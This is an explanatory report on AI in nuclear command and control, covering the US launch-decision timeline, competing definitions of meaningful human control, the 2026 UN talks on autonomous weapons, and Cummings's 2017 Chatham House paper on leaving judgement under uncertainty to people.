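# Chatham House, military AI and meaningful human control over nuclear decisions

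## How a nuclear decision is made and where AI enters

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the people, sensors, computers, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. The five nuclear-weapon states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five see value in using artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of NC3, Saltini found in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), a study for the European Leadership Network. Their governments also say that people will keep control of the decision, but experts and officials disagree about how much human involvement this requires. For example, a president might approve a launch after software has classified the warning and ranked the options. Some would call this human control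 because a person gave the order, while others would ask how much was left for the president to decide. Much of the disagreement is about "meaningful human control", a contested standard that requires people to have enough information, time and power over a weapon or decision for the outcome to be theirs.

Four publications from Chatham House, an independent policy institute in London, are directly relevant to nuclear decisions and AI. According to its *About us* page, the institute takes no positions on policy issues, so each publication gives its authors' own views. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) examines cases in which states came near to using nuclear weapons. M. L. Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017). *Uncertainty and Complexity in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2022) applies ideas from the study of complex systems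 to nuclear policy. Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), an article in the institute's magazine, covers AI in early warning and decision support.

### From sensor to launch

Researchers know far more about the American system than about any other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. These support the authority of the president, who alone can order nuclear use and needs nobody's agreement. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement that the military always be able to carry out a president's order and that no weapon ever launch or detonate by accident or without such an order. The two parts of this requirement conflict, because each extra check against a mistaken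 launch can also delay a genuine order.

The political scientist Peter Feaver separates cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. Knight-Boyle (2025) uses this distinction to explain the procedure in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. When the president starts the conversation and no attack is on the way, there is no deadline, and officers can ask questions and call in advisers. But Cold War planners designed the system to move at the speed a surprise attack would require.

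Preparation for a nuclear decision starts years before it is made. Planners at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear operations, use presidential guidance to select targets and then develop strike options. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict. A military aide who travels with the president carries the finished set of options, known as the "black book", in a briefcase.

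Suppose Russia launches intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) from its own territory. Infrared sensors on US satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, and ground stations pass the data to STRATCOM, the US–Canadian air defence command NORAD and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams then judge whether an attack is under way and how confident they are. They rely on dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack before anyone treats it as real. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two sources must be independent and use "different physical principles", such as radar and infrared. Something that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor should then not affect the other. In 1983, for example, sunlight on clouds set off a false alarm in the Soviet satellite system, which the duty officer, Stanislav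 Petrov, declined to believe. The sunlight would not have produced a radar track.

If confidence is high enough, officers open an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably go straight to the president. The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the strike options. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others join if they can be reached, but the president does not have to follow anyone's advice. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference. The president can choose an option from the black book, ask STRATCOM to devise a new one, or wait.

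To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit", which only proves identity. The Pentagon command center then encrypts and broadcasts the order. According to Knight-Boyle, the message is about 150 characters long and contains the strike plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Missile crews check the message against codes from their own safes, enter the plan and turn their keys together. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 ICBMs, and the "votes" of two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

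### The time budget

Land-based missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), and missiles from submarines near the US coast perhaps half that. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worked out a schedule for the half hour in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), which is slightly condensed here.

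| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missile plumes |
| 4 | Warning teams report a first level of confidence |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses and authenticates; the Pentagon sends the order |
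| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to launch |

On this schedule the president has about eight minutes, including the briefing. That fits the usual published figure. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts allow the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, deducts the time officials need to establish that the attack is real, and estimates that this leaves two to three minutes at best. These are all outsiders' estimates. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, calculates an upper limit by subtracting only the launch procedures, which he puts at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. That leaves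 at most 18 to 28 minutes, which Lewis points out the warning crews and the president have to share.

A submarine-launched warhead that arrives after fifteen minutes would land while the president in Blair's timeline was still deliberating. Cortino and Murphy expect hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre and are harder to track, to shorten decision time further.

The table also shows that, in Blair's schedule, the president is on the line, and may already have heard the options, before the ground radars can detect anything. Knight-Boyle likewise notes that a president under pressure might order a launch before the radar data arrive. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. This requirement, known as dual phenomenology, therefore constrains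 those who assess the warning but does not bind the president.

The time pressure comes from launch on warning, a posture that allows a state to retaliate after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. American officials prefer the term "launch under attack". Missiles in silos are fixed targets, and a president who waits may lose them. Supporters argue that the option to launch them before they are hit strengthens deterrence. Critics answer that it pushes a president to act on a warning that could be false. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War.

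The deadline is stricter in some cases than in others. Submarines at sea could survive a first strike and bombers could leave their bases early, so a president could wait and still retaliate. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, notes that a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons and keep gathering information, though waiting has disadvantages in some circumstances. It also describes situations in which the deadline is hours or days away. The ten-minute deadline applies to one scenario, a large attack on the United States with little notice, which is also where faster analysis is most tempting.

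### Three places for AI

During the Cold War, Saltini recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union already used automation in NC3 for parts of early warning, launch logistics and missile targeting. Both found the systems prone to false alarms and concluded that people had to verify the data. That software followed fixed rules. Messmer explains that a rules-based system reaches its answers consistently and anyone can replicate them, while newer systems based on neural networks recognise patterns in data in ways that people struggle to explain and cannot always reproduce.

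Discussion of newer AI has focused on strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

Strategic warning includes early warning, meaning the satellites, radars and analysts that detect a missile launch and judge whether it is an attack, along with wider intelligence about an adversary's forces. AI could merge data from many sensors, tell warheads from decoys and spot a faulty instrument. It could also raise an alarm when there is no attack (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). The public record is firmest in this area. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US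 Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. Agahi also reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. These are development projects, not operational systems.

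A decision-support system gathers, ranks or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. According to Saltini and colleagues, modern NC3 already uses automation to characterise threats from raw sensor data, report continuously on the readiness of nuclear forces, set out options and their consequences for commanders, and compose launch messages once a person has decided. They expect AI to go further and recommend courses of action within moments. General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, confirmed the general direction when he said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop, but he did not specify which models it would use or where in the command.

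Adaptive targeting means revising and reordering targets as new intelligence comes in. Human planners can already do this in a crisis. Knight-Boyle found that they can plan a small new strike fairly quickly but would have no time for one that needed hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives, partly because lawyers must review every plan. Saltini and colleagues suggest that AI tools could generate and rank alternative strikes continuously. They regard this as a secondary use, and their case for it rests on official hints and the work of research centres.

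The three authors acknowledge that they rely on inference. Large parts of NC3 are secret, so they "connected the dots" from open sources. One example is a new US Navy data link. Its maker, BAE Systems, does not mention AI, but they conclude from the specifications and STRATCOM's stated aims that the next version will probably include it. They also take the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with US nuclear weapons laboratories as a sign that integration is under way. That inference is weaker, because the arrangements they describe cover research tasks and model evaluation, and testing a model's knowledge of nuclear matters does not connect it to a warning centre. It is safe to say that the US military automates much of its warning and wants AI to help with more, but these sources do not establish whether a modern neural network has any part in a live nuclear alert.

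The evidence is weaker still for other countries. Saltini sorted evidence of interest in AI for NC3 into official and expert sources, and every entry for Russia came from experts. SIPRI (2026), in a survey of China, India and the United States, draws on technical journals, media and industry reports because official clarity is lacking. The systems also differ. The United States and Russia are modernising vast Cold War networks, while China has a simpler and newer base to build on. India and Pakistan place decisions under collective bodies, with command hubs close to their political centres. Su and colleagues note that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for command and control, so "AI in NC3" may mean quite different things in Beijing and Washington.

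### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement come from debates about autonomous weapons in general. With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person approves. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) traces this sense to a 2012 US Defense Department definition, under which a person must select and authorise specific targets. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

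American launch procedure puts people in the loop at several points, from the president's choice to the crews' keys. The NPT five, India and Pakistan have all pledged, in varying words, to keep nuclear weapons, or decisions about their use, under human control. Terms such as "in the loop" fit less well earlier in the process. Software that filters missile tracks does not engage targets, so the 2012 definition does not cover it. Yet if the software discards a track as false before an analyst sees it, it has acted without anyone's approval, even though the launch decision that follows can still have a human in the loop.

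## Competing definitions of meaningful human control

Meaningful human control began as a campaign phrase about conventional weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the British group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems. The group worried about weapons that would find and attack targets on their own, and wanted people to keep meaningful control over each attack. In 2014 governments began to discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The phrase soon became central to the talks.

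Part of the term's appeal was its vagueness. Almost any government could agree that people should control weapons, and the word "meaningful" left open how much control that takes. Liu and Xu note that the term still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous, and Russia rejects it. Most of those who tried to define it were thinking of drones and missiles rather than a president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, though some experts now want to extend the standard to decision-support systems.

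### What the definitions require

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out Article 36's version of meaningful human control in a 2016 briefing paper. They start from two cases they expect most people to find unacceptable. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer gives the cue, without any real awareness of what is happening. To rule out both, they call for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and for accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. They also require that a person have time to judge and intervene, and that someone be accountable for the result.

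The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses on human control over two functions, selecting a target and attacking it. An autonomous weapon performs both without further human intervention, so its user may not know exactly what it will strike, or when. A drone that only takes off and navigates by itself does not raise this problem. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the kinds of target and on the area and length of the operation, along with supervision that allows people to switch the weapon off. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes realistic testing and predictable targeting functions as essential to making human control meaningful. It also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, since a civilian bus used to carry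 troops may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon finds it.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, proposed a less demanding standard in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). The operator must make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, and must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful. Designers must have tested the weapon, and the operator must have been properly trained to use it. These conditions can all be met before the weapon is fired, and Horowitz and Scharre do not require that anyone be able to call it back afterwards.

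The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven moved the question away from the operator altogether in a 2018 paper. They built on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. As Liu and Xu explain it, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and that they own as theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for machines:

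- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If there is good reason to hold fire, the system as a whole should hold fire.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person, in design or in use, who understood what the system could do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

A system could in principle meet both conditions with nobody watching it. It could also fail both while an operator approves every shot.

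The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the right level varies with the weapon, the mission and the setting. They also distinguish judgement about using force from manual control of the weapon. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires rigorous testing, trained operators, understandable interfaces, procedures for switching functions on and off, and, for some systems, approval by senior officials.

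UN Secretary-General António Guterres published a report on autonomous weapons in 2024 that mostly gathers governments' views, so it is more a list than a definition of human control. Broadly, it lists the ability to understand the system and foresee its effects, to limit its targets, area and running time, and to supervise it closely enough to intervene or deactivate it. Guterres himself called for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight.

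Diplomats in the CCW talks eventually settled on a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), calls for such control and lists ways to secure it. For example, a human must assess the legal obligations, commanders must limit the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself, and the system must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. Under the draft, states should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

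*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on two earlier reviews that found the same four elements in most of these definitions: training and clear information, a real means of intervening with enough time to use it, testing for reliable behaviour, and accountability throughout the system's life. The definitions differ mainly in who must have these things, and when.

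| Definition | Information | Time | Understanding | Power to intervene | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Accurate, on aim, weapon and surroundings | Enough to judge and act | Transparent, predictable technology | Yes, in time to matter | Someone answers for the result |
| ICRC | Enough to foresee and limit effects | Limits on how long the weapon operates | Predictable, explainable functions | Supervision and deactivation | Users must comply with the law |
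| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough to judge whether the attack is lawful | No minimum | Through testing and training | Not needed after launch | Rests on a conscious decision |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | System must respond to relevant facts and reasons | No minimum | At least one person in the chain | Not needed by an operator | Must trace to that person |
| US directive | Clear feedback on the system's status | Whatever is "appropriate" | Through training and doctrine | Procedures for deactivation | Commanders and operators |
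| Secretary-General's 2024 report | Enough to foresee effects | Limits on how long the weapon operates | Of how the system works | Supervise, intervene, deactivate | Stays with humans |
| GGE on LAWS, 2025 draft | Clear interfaces and instructions | Deactivation "in a timely manner" | Of capabilities and limits | Deactivation or self-destruction | Cannot pass to machines |

The time column is the weakest. Several definitions ask for "enough" time or "timely" action, and none gives a number.

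### Twenty seconds to approve a target

Suppose software marks a vehicle as a mobile missile launcher and shows an officer one image and a confidence score. The officer has 20 seconds to approve or reject a strike before the vehicle reaches a tunnel. Nothing fires without approval, so there is a human in the loop. At this pace, one officer could decide on 180 targets in an hour.

This is probably not meaningful control by Article 36's standard. The officer can say no but has little basis for doing so, much like the person in Roff and Moyes's example who fires when the computer gives the cue. The officer can stop the strike but may be unable to foresee its effects, so the control probably also falls short when judged by the abilities in the Secretary-General's report.

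The ICRC's test is harder to apply. A person did intervene, because the officer authorised the attack after the software found the target. But if the officer had no way to check the software's choice, it is doubtful that the officer selected the target.

Horowitz and Scharre's answer depends on what happened before the 20 seconds began. One officer may have followed this launcher on drone footage for a week and know from training that the software sometimes mistakes fuel tankers for launchers. That officer could make an informed decision in 20 seconds, or in five, but one who came on shift a minute ago could not. Both have the same screen and deadline, which suggests that a minimum time would be a poor test on its own.

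Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the whole arrangement, not just the officer. Their tracking condition requires it to respond to relevant facts, such as a school bus stopped beside the launcher. If the software looks only for launchers and the single image is too tight to show the bus, tracking fails, however careful the officer is. Tracing could still succeed if the outcome leads back to a commander who knew the software's error rate and chose the 20-second procedure anyway. This seems right about blame, because it reaches the person who set up the rushed procedure. It also means that the officer's approval may add nothing to the control.

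Under the US directive, 20 seconds might be appropriate for shooting down an incoming missile but inappropriate for a strike in a crowded town. That flexibility is sensible for a military that uses many kinds of weapon, but outsiders can't easily say that a given procedure breaks the rule.

Pakistan's delegation to the UN talks distinguished human judgement from human control, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report on the negotiations in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21. The delegation defined judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. It defined control as the ability to put that judgement into effect by starting, stopping or changing the attack. By these definitions, the officer who has just come on shift has control but very little judgement. An analyst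 who spots the school bus on another screen but has no line to the officer can judge the attack but can't stop or change it.

The same distinction applies to nuclear decisions. In Blair's timeline, the president has about eight minutes, far more than 20 seconds, and can always say no. But it is uncertain whether anyone could use that time to check a warning that software has already filtered. As with the two officers, a president who had rehearsed the procedure and knew how such warnings go wrong would be in a better position than one who had not.

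### Was control ever continuous?

Some versions of meaningful human control seem to require that a person be able to intervene until the moment of impact. Horowitz and Scharre have argued that this was never the practice in war. An archer cannot call back an arrow. Bomber crews in the Second World War could not influence a bomb after releasing it, and most bombs landed far from the aiming point. Homing torpedoes and missiles have steered themselves to targets for decades. On this view, a definition that most weapons in history would fail is too strict and does little to identify what is new in autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre instead locate human control in the decision to fire, made with a reasonable idea of what would follow.

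People have to exercise whatever control they have over a nuclear missile strike before the order goes out, so a definition that focuses on the quality of the decision, as Horowitz and Scharre's does, is more useful here than one that relies on someone being able to switch off the weapon in flight.

The historical argument shows that control does not have to be continuous, but it leaves open how much of the target selection people can hand over and still be in control. An arrow or an unguided bomb may miss, but it does not switch targets on the way. With an autonomous weapon, part of the selection happens after a person has launched it. Horowitz and Scharre answer that the operator must know enough about how the weapon will behave. That requirement depends heavily on testing, and it is harder to meet for software whose behaviour in new conditions is difficult to predict.

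### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", a phrase they credit to a 2023 paper by Devitt. In Devitt's version, commanders would decide beforehand, within firm bounds, what an autonomous system may do in a range of situations, much as patients write advance directives to guide their doctors. Hepworth and colleagues base their own version on mission command, a doctrine with roots in the Prussian army and now common in Western forces. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates, which in their proposal include machines, decide how to carry it out.

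They give practical reasons for the change. An enemy can jam the link between an operator and a drone, which removes any control that depends on the link just when the fighting is worst. Constant supervision also gives up the speed that made the machine attractive. They see it as paradoxical to buy autonomous systems and then restrict them until they are no longer autonomous. They also reject the idea that responsibility would vanish, because a chain of human decisions always precedes the deployment of a weapon.

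This is a fair objection to control as they define it, where an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. Neither Horowitz and Scharre nor Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require this kind of control. A commander who sets clear limits for a well-tested weapon and understands how it will behave may already satisfy both accounts, so part of the disagreement is about what "control" means.

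The proposal itself has a harder problem. Mission command works among people because they trust one another and share an understanding of what the commander wants. In their own comparison of Western doctrines, Hepworth and colleagues report that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, and that shared understanding and the commander's intent carry over only in some contexts. They expect commanders to develop confidence in a machine's behaviour instead, but that confidence comes from testing and predictability, which the older definitions already require.

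Mission command also fits nuclear use badly, because it gives subordinates room to decide and American launch procedure leaves missile crews almost none. It might describe some of the work that supports a launch decision, such as when a system moves sensors to watch a suspected launch site.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked the group of experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last clause left open whether the result would be a treaty, and the consensus rule let any of the 128 parties block agreement. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Russia and the United States were among the opponents of new binding rules and argued that existing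 law was enough, according to a Reuters interview with the group's chair carried by ThePrint. Other states saw a gap in existing law, because the law of armed conflict places duties on states and individuals, not machines.

The final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By Thursday, the paragraphs on the human role were still so contentious that the chair moved them from the open debate to an informal meeting that evening (United Nations transcript, 2026). Several delegations, including Switzerland and Austria, said the text was already the minimum they could accept.

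American and Russian diplomats weakened the UN text further on the last day by securing deep cuts, including the removal of a requirement that humans review targets chosen by AI, according to a Washington Post report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua dispatch on the same story, adds that they secured the cuts in a closed meeting to which each country brought about ten lawyers. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

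Hankyoreh 21 compared the adopted report with the June draft and found that the adopted version had dropped the words predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It had also dropped the limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself, and the rule that a weapon may not materially change its targets or mission without a person's approval. Russia, India and Israel had complained that terms such as "explainability" were unclear. A team from the University of Nottingham then offered definitions; explainability, for example, would mean understanding a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour under foreseeable conditions of use. Turkey argued that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. The dropped provisions would have spelled out what the "understanding" column in the table above means.

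Delegates also disagreed about word order. The June draft called for "human judgement and control", but some states wanted "control and human judgement". In the first version, "human" applies to both nouns. Portugal, Pakistan and others objected that the second would allow a machine to exercise control. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the United States and others had "human control" removed.

The states did agree on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. The adopted text describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and lethally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but warns that the description leaves key questions open. Earlier drafts covered only components that were functionally integrated with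 a weapon. The new wording could cover any sensor or analysis software that can supply information for an attack, which may be broader than the drafters intended.

In another respect, the description is narrow. Read literally, it excludes the officer with 20 seconds, because a person intervenes before the weapon fires. It would exclude a nuclear launch ordered by a president for the same reason, no matter how much of the warning and advice came from software. The text does not specify how much a person must do to count as intervening.

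Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. The CCW's review conference in November did not start negotiations. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the 128 countries agreed to keep talking until 2028, and attributes the failure to Russia. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States as well. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

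The American standard was changing too. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Tan notes that several provisions of the 2023 version resemble those the United States had helped remove from the UN text, including checks that rely on human judgement. The government had not published a new version by late September.

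## Cummings (2017): leave judgement under uncertainty to people

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, Cummings (2017) started with the task, asking how much uncertainty it involves and whether a computer can cope with it. Most definitions of meaningful human control instead list what a person must know and be able to do. Cummings concluded that computers can beat people at some routine work, but that people are better when a decision needs judgement and the facts are unclear.

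The paper is mainly about drones, driverless cars and the companies that build them. Cummings uses the phrase "meaningful human control" once in her argument, when she describes an autonomous weapon as a drone that selects and engages targets without it. She never defines the phrase, and she does not discuss nuclear weapons. Even the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal best known for its warnings about nuclear war, treated the paper as a study of who would lead in AI when Ivers (2017) reviewed it in *Who will have the AI edge?*

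### How a machine decides

Cummings distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows written if-then rules and is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output unless something breaks. An autonomous system uses probabilities to estimate, from sensor data, which action is likely to turn out best, and it may respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

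People usually perceive something, think about it and then act, which Cummings calls the perception–cognition–action loop. Engineers build a similar loop into machines. Sensors collect data, and software combines them into a "world model", an internal picture of the surroundings that needs constant updating. Another program uses the model to choose an action. If the world model is wrong or out of date, the action will probably be wrong too, however good the program that chooses it.

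For a computer, this makes flying easier than driving. A drone can navigate with little more than a map of routes, obstacles and no-fly zones, plus a radar to check that the way is clear. A driverless car has to track every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist and estimate where each will be in a few seconds. It has no time to work through every possibility, so it acts on a best guess.

### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

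To work out which tasks suit a machine, Cummings extends a scheme that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Rasmussen distinguished behaviour based on skills, rules and knowledge. Cummings adds a fourth level, expertise, and ranks the four by increasing uncertainty, with expertise at the top.

Cummings takes most of her examples from flying. A pilot who reads the dials and keeps the aircraft level is using a skill, which an autopilot can reproduce with equations as long as its sensors work. When a fire light comes on, the pilot steadies the aircraft and then looks up the procedure in the manual. This is rule-based behaviour, and computers are often good at it too, provided the rules cover the situation.

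People use knowledge-based reasoning when the rules no longer fit the situation. In 2009 a US Airways jet lost both engines to a bird strike just after leaving New York. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had to imagine the outcome of each option, and chose to land on the Hudson River. No autopilot at the time could have done this. All 155 people on board survived. Experts go further and rely on intuition and a quick assessment of the situation, because comparing every option would take too long.

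The 2017 paper mostly implies that people should do more of a task as its uncertainty increases. Cummings made the link explicit in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which cites the earlier paper and calls the level of uncertainty "key to understanding how much human control could and should be exerted".

Her test for a weapon is whether it can resolve ambiguity well enough to produce an acceptable result. Many countries already had missiles that could hit a fixed target on a military base. A drone that hunts an individual would have to determine from live images that it had found the right person and that the strike would kill nobody else. In 2017 she thought that no drone could do this and that letting one decide was "still several years away".

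Cummings's evidence about machine vision was already a few years old in 2017. One well-known algorithm from 2012 categorised images correctly 15.8 per cent of the time when choosing from some 22,000 categories. Others reached 60 to 70 per cent with 1,000 categories. Cummings writes that training required 10 million labelled images in both studies, though the title of the 2012 study refers to unsupervised learning, which works without labels. She notes that people learn from far fewer examples and can name far more than 22,000 things.

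These numbers support Cummings's case less than they seem to. Random guessing among 22,000 categories would be right once in 22,000 tries, so the algorithm was already about 3,500 times better than chance. Its score is also a poor guide to how well software would do if it only had to tell warheads from decoys. Cummings's argument about what she calls brittleness is stronger. An algorithm that learns from data may fail on events missing from that data, even ones that differ only slightly from those it contains, and nobody can guarantee that it won't. That argument does not depend on the 2012 score, although how far it applies to the models of 2026 is disputed.

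### The ladder in a nuclear alert

The table below extends Cummings's reasoning by applying her ladder to the American nuclear system. She did not apply it to nuclear weapons herself, so the table does not represent her own view.

| Task | Rung | Source of uncertainty | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a missile on course | Skill | Very little, since instruments measure the error | Machine |
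| Checking that a launch message is authentic | Rule | Very little, since the codes either match or don't | Machine |
| Turning satellite and radar data into tracks | Rule, sometimes knowledge | Clutter, decoys, faulty sensors | Machine, with people checking |
| Judging whether a warning is real | Knowledge | New kinds of error, deception, missing data | People, with help from software |
| Working out what the adversary wants and how to respond | Expertise | Intentions, politics, consequences | People |

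The top and bottom rows are easy to accept. The second is odd because the United States has missile crews compare codes, though a computer could do it. The crews are there to make an unauthorised or accidental launch harder, whether or not they compare codes better than software does. Cummings acknowledges that ethics and policy also bear on how much people should supervise a machine, but she ranks tasks only by difficulty. Someone who relied on her ranking alone could automate steps that are valuable because a person has to carry them out.

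Judging a warning partly involves applying rules. One is dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor to agree, and a computer could easily check that. But in Blair's timeline, the ground radar data arrives several minutes after the satellite data. Until then the rule can't settle the question, and someone has to use knowledge-based reasoning, in Cummings's sense, to decide how seriously to take a single source.

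Her case for people is harder to make when the decision is a president's. Experts can decide quickly because they have built mental models over many years. Pilots fly thousands of hours and practise engine failures in simulators, but no president has faced a real nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that machines lack experience too, because there are no training data for fighting nuclear wars. War games could supply some, and Cummings has observed that computers excel in controlled and simulated settings, according to Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable*. But a model trained on war games would learn their designers' assumptions about how leaders behave.

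So the ladder gives a good reason to doubt a machine's judgement in a nuclear crisis. It shows that a president's judgement was probably better than a machine's in 2017, but not that it would be good.

### The trouble with "automated" and "autonomous"

Cummings's first distinction does not sort real systems cleanly into automated and autonomous. A trained neural network performs a long series of multiplications and additions using numbers, called weights, that are set in training. If engineers then freeze the weights, the network will give the same answer to the same image every time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. This determinism should make it automated. Yet nobody wrote its rules, and it typically produces a probability, which should make it autonomous. Even a chatbot varies its answers largely because its software picks words partly at random, and engineers can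 often switch that off.

Older software has the same problem. Many radar trackers use a Kalman filter, a 1960 method that combines each new reading with a prediction of where the object should be. Engineers wrote every line of the code and its output is repeatable, but the filter works with probabilities throughout.

A government that promised to keep autonomous systems, as Cummings defines them, out of missile warning could still install a frozen neural network that discards suspicious tracks. It could argue that the network is not autonomous because it always gives the same output for the same input.

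Repeatable software isn't necessarily safe, either. A rule-based warning system that mistakes sunlit clouds for missiles will make the same mistake whenever it receives the same data. Officers also need to know how the software will behave when the data are new. In her 2019 article, Cummings gave the example of a deep-learning algorithm that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but not at odd angles, such as a bus on its side. A frozen network would repeat such errors just as reliably, so brittleness is a better guide to the risk than determinism.

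She has changed the distinction somewhat since 2017. In the 2019 article, automated systems apply clear rules to unambiguous data, autonomous systems have to handle an unstructured world, and many systems fall in between. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021), a US ethics institute, she still used probabilistic reasoning as the dividing line and counted remote-controlled cars as automation. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, instead plots systems on two scales, one for how dangerous a failure would be and one for how non-deterministic the system is.

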